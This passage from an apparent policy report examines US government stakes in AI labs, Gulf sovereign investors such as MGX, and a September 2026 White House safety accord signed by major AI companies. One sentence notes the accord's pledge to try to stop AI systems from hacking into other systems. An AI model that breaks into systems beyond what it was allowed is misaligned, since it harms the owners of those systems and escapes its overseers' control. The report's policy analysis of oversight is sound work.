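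- **Replace it.** The government could require MGX to sell to American or allied investors, which it could also do if the lab remained private.

Recent practice suggests that the US government would keep Gulf investors. Washington accepted MGX, an Emirati state fund, as an owner of TikTok's American business and invited sovereign funds into Pax Silica. Dubach also lists MGX with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, the $500 billion data centre plan that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. MGX was therefore involved from the start in the closest thing America has had to a national AI building programme.

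### What Washington has chosen instead

In mid-2026, when the administration discussed taking about 5% of OpenAI, advocates of public ownership gave mostly domestic reasons, such as sharing the gains. The plan would have barely reduced foreign shareholders' stakes. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, an investor with 2% would still have 1.9%.

A stake might even make the US government more eager for Gulf deals. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. The government would gain whenever OpenAI found a large foreign customer or a cheap place to build, and it also decides whether the chips may be exported there. Separate departments can handle ownership and licensing, but both answer to the president.

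The administration's main response to the safety failures was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Trump said it was "morally binding".

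The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of the terms in these three accounts deals with foreign investors or overseas data centres. When the companies signed, MGX held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and HUMAIN held shares in xAI's parent company.

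The accord also shows how close the administration is to the companies it would have to supervise. Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the White House, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund that supports Trump. State control would put officials with such donors in charge of the donors' own companies. This tie is domestic, but it also bears on the premise that the government would be more independent than the labs.

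Sacks presented the pact as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The pact refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so Congress or the White House could add stricter duties, such as telling the auditors which foreign states own shares and checking how a lab protects its models in the Gulf.
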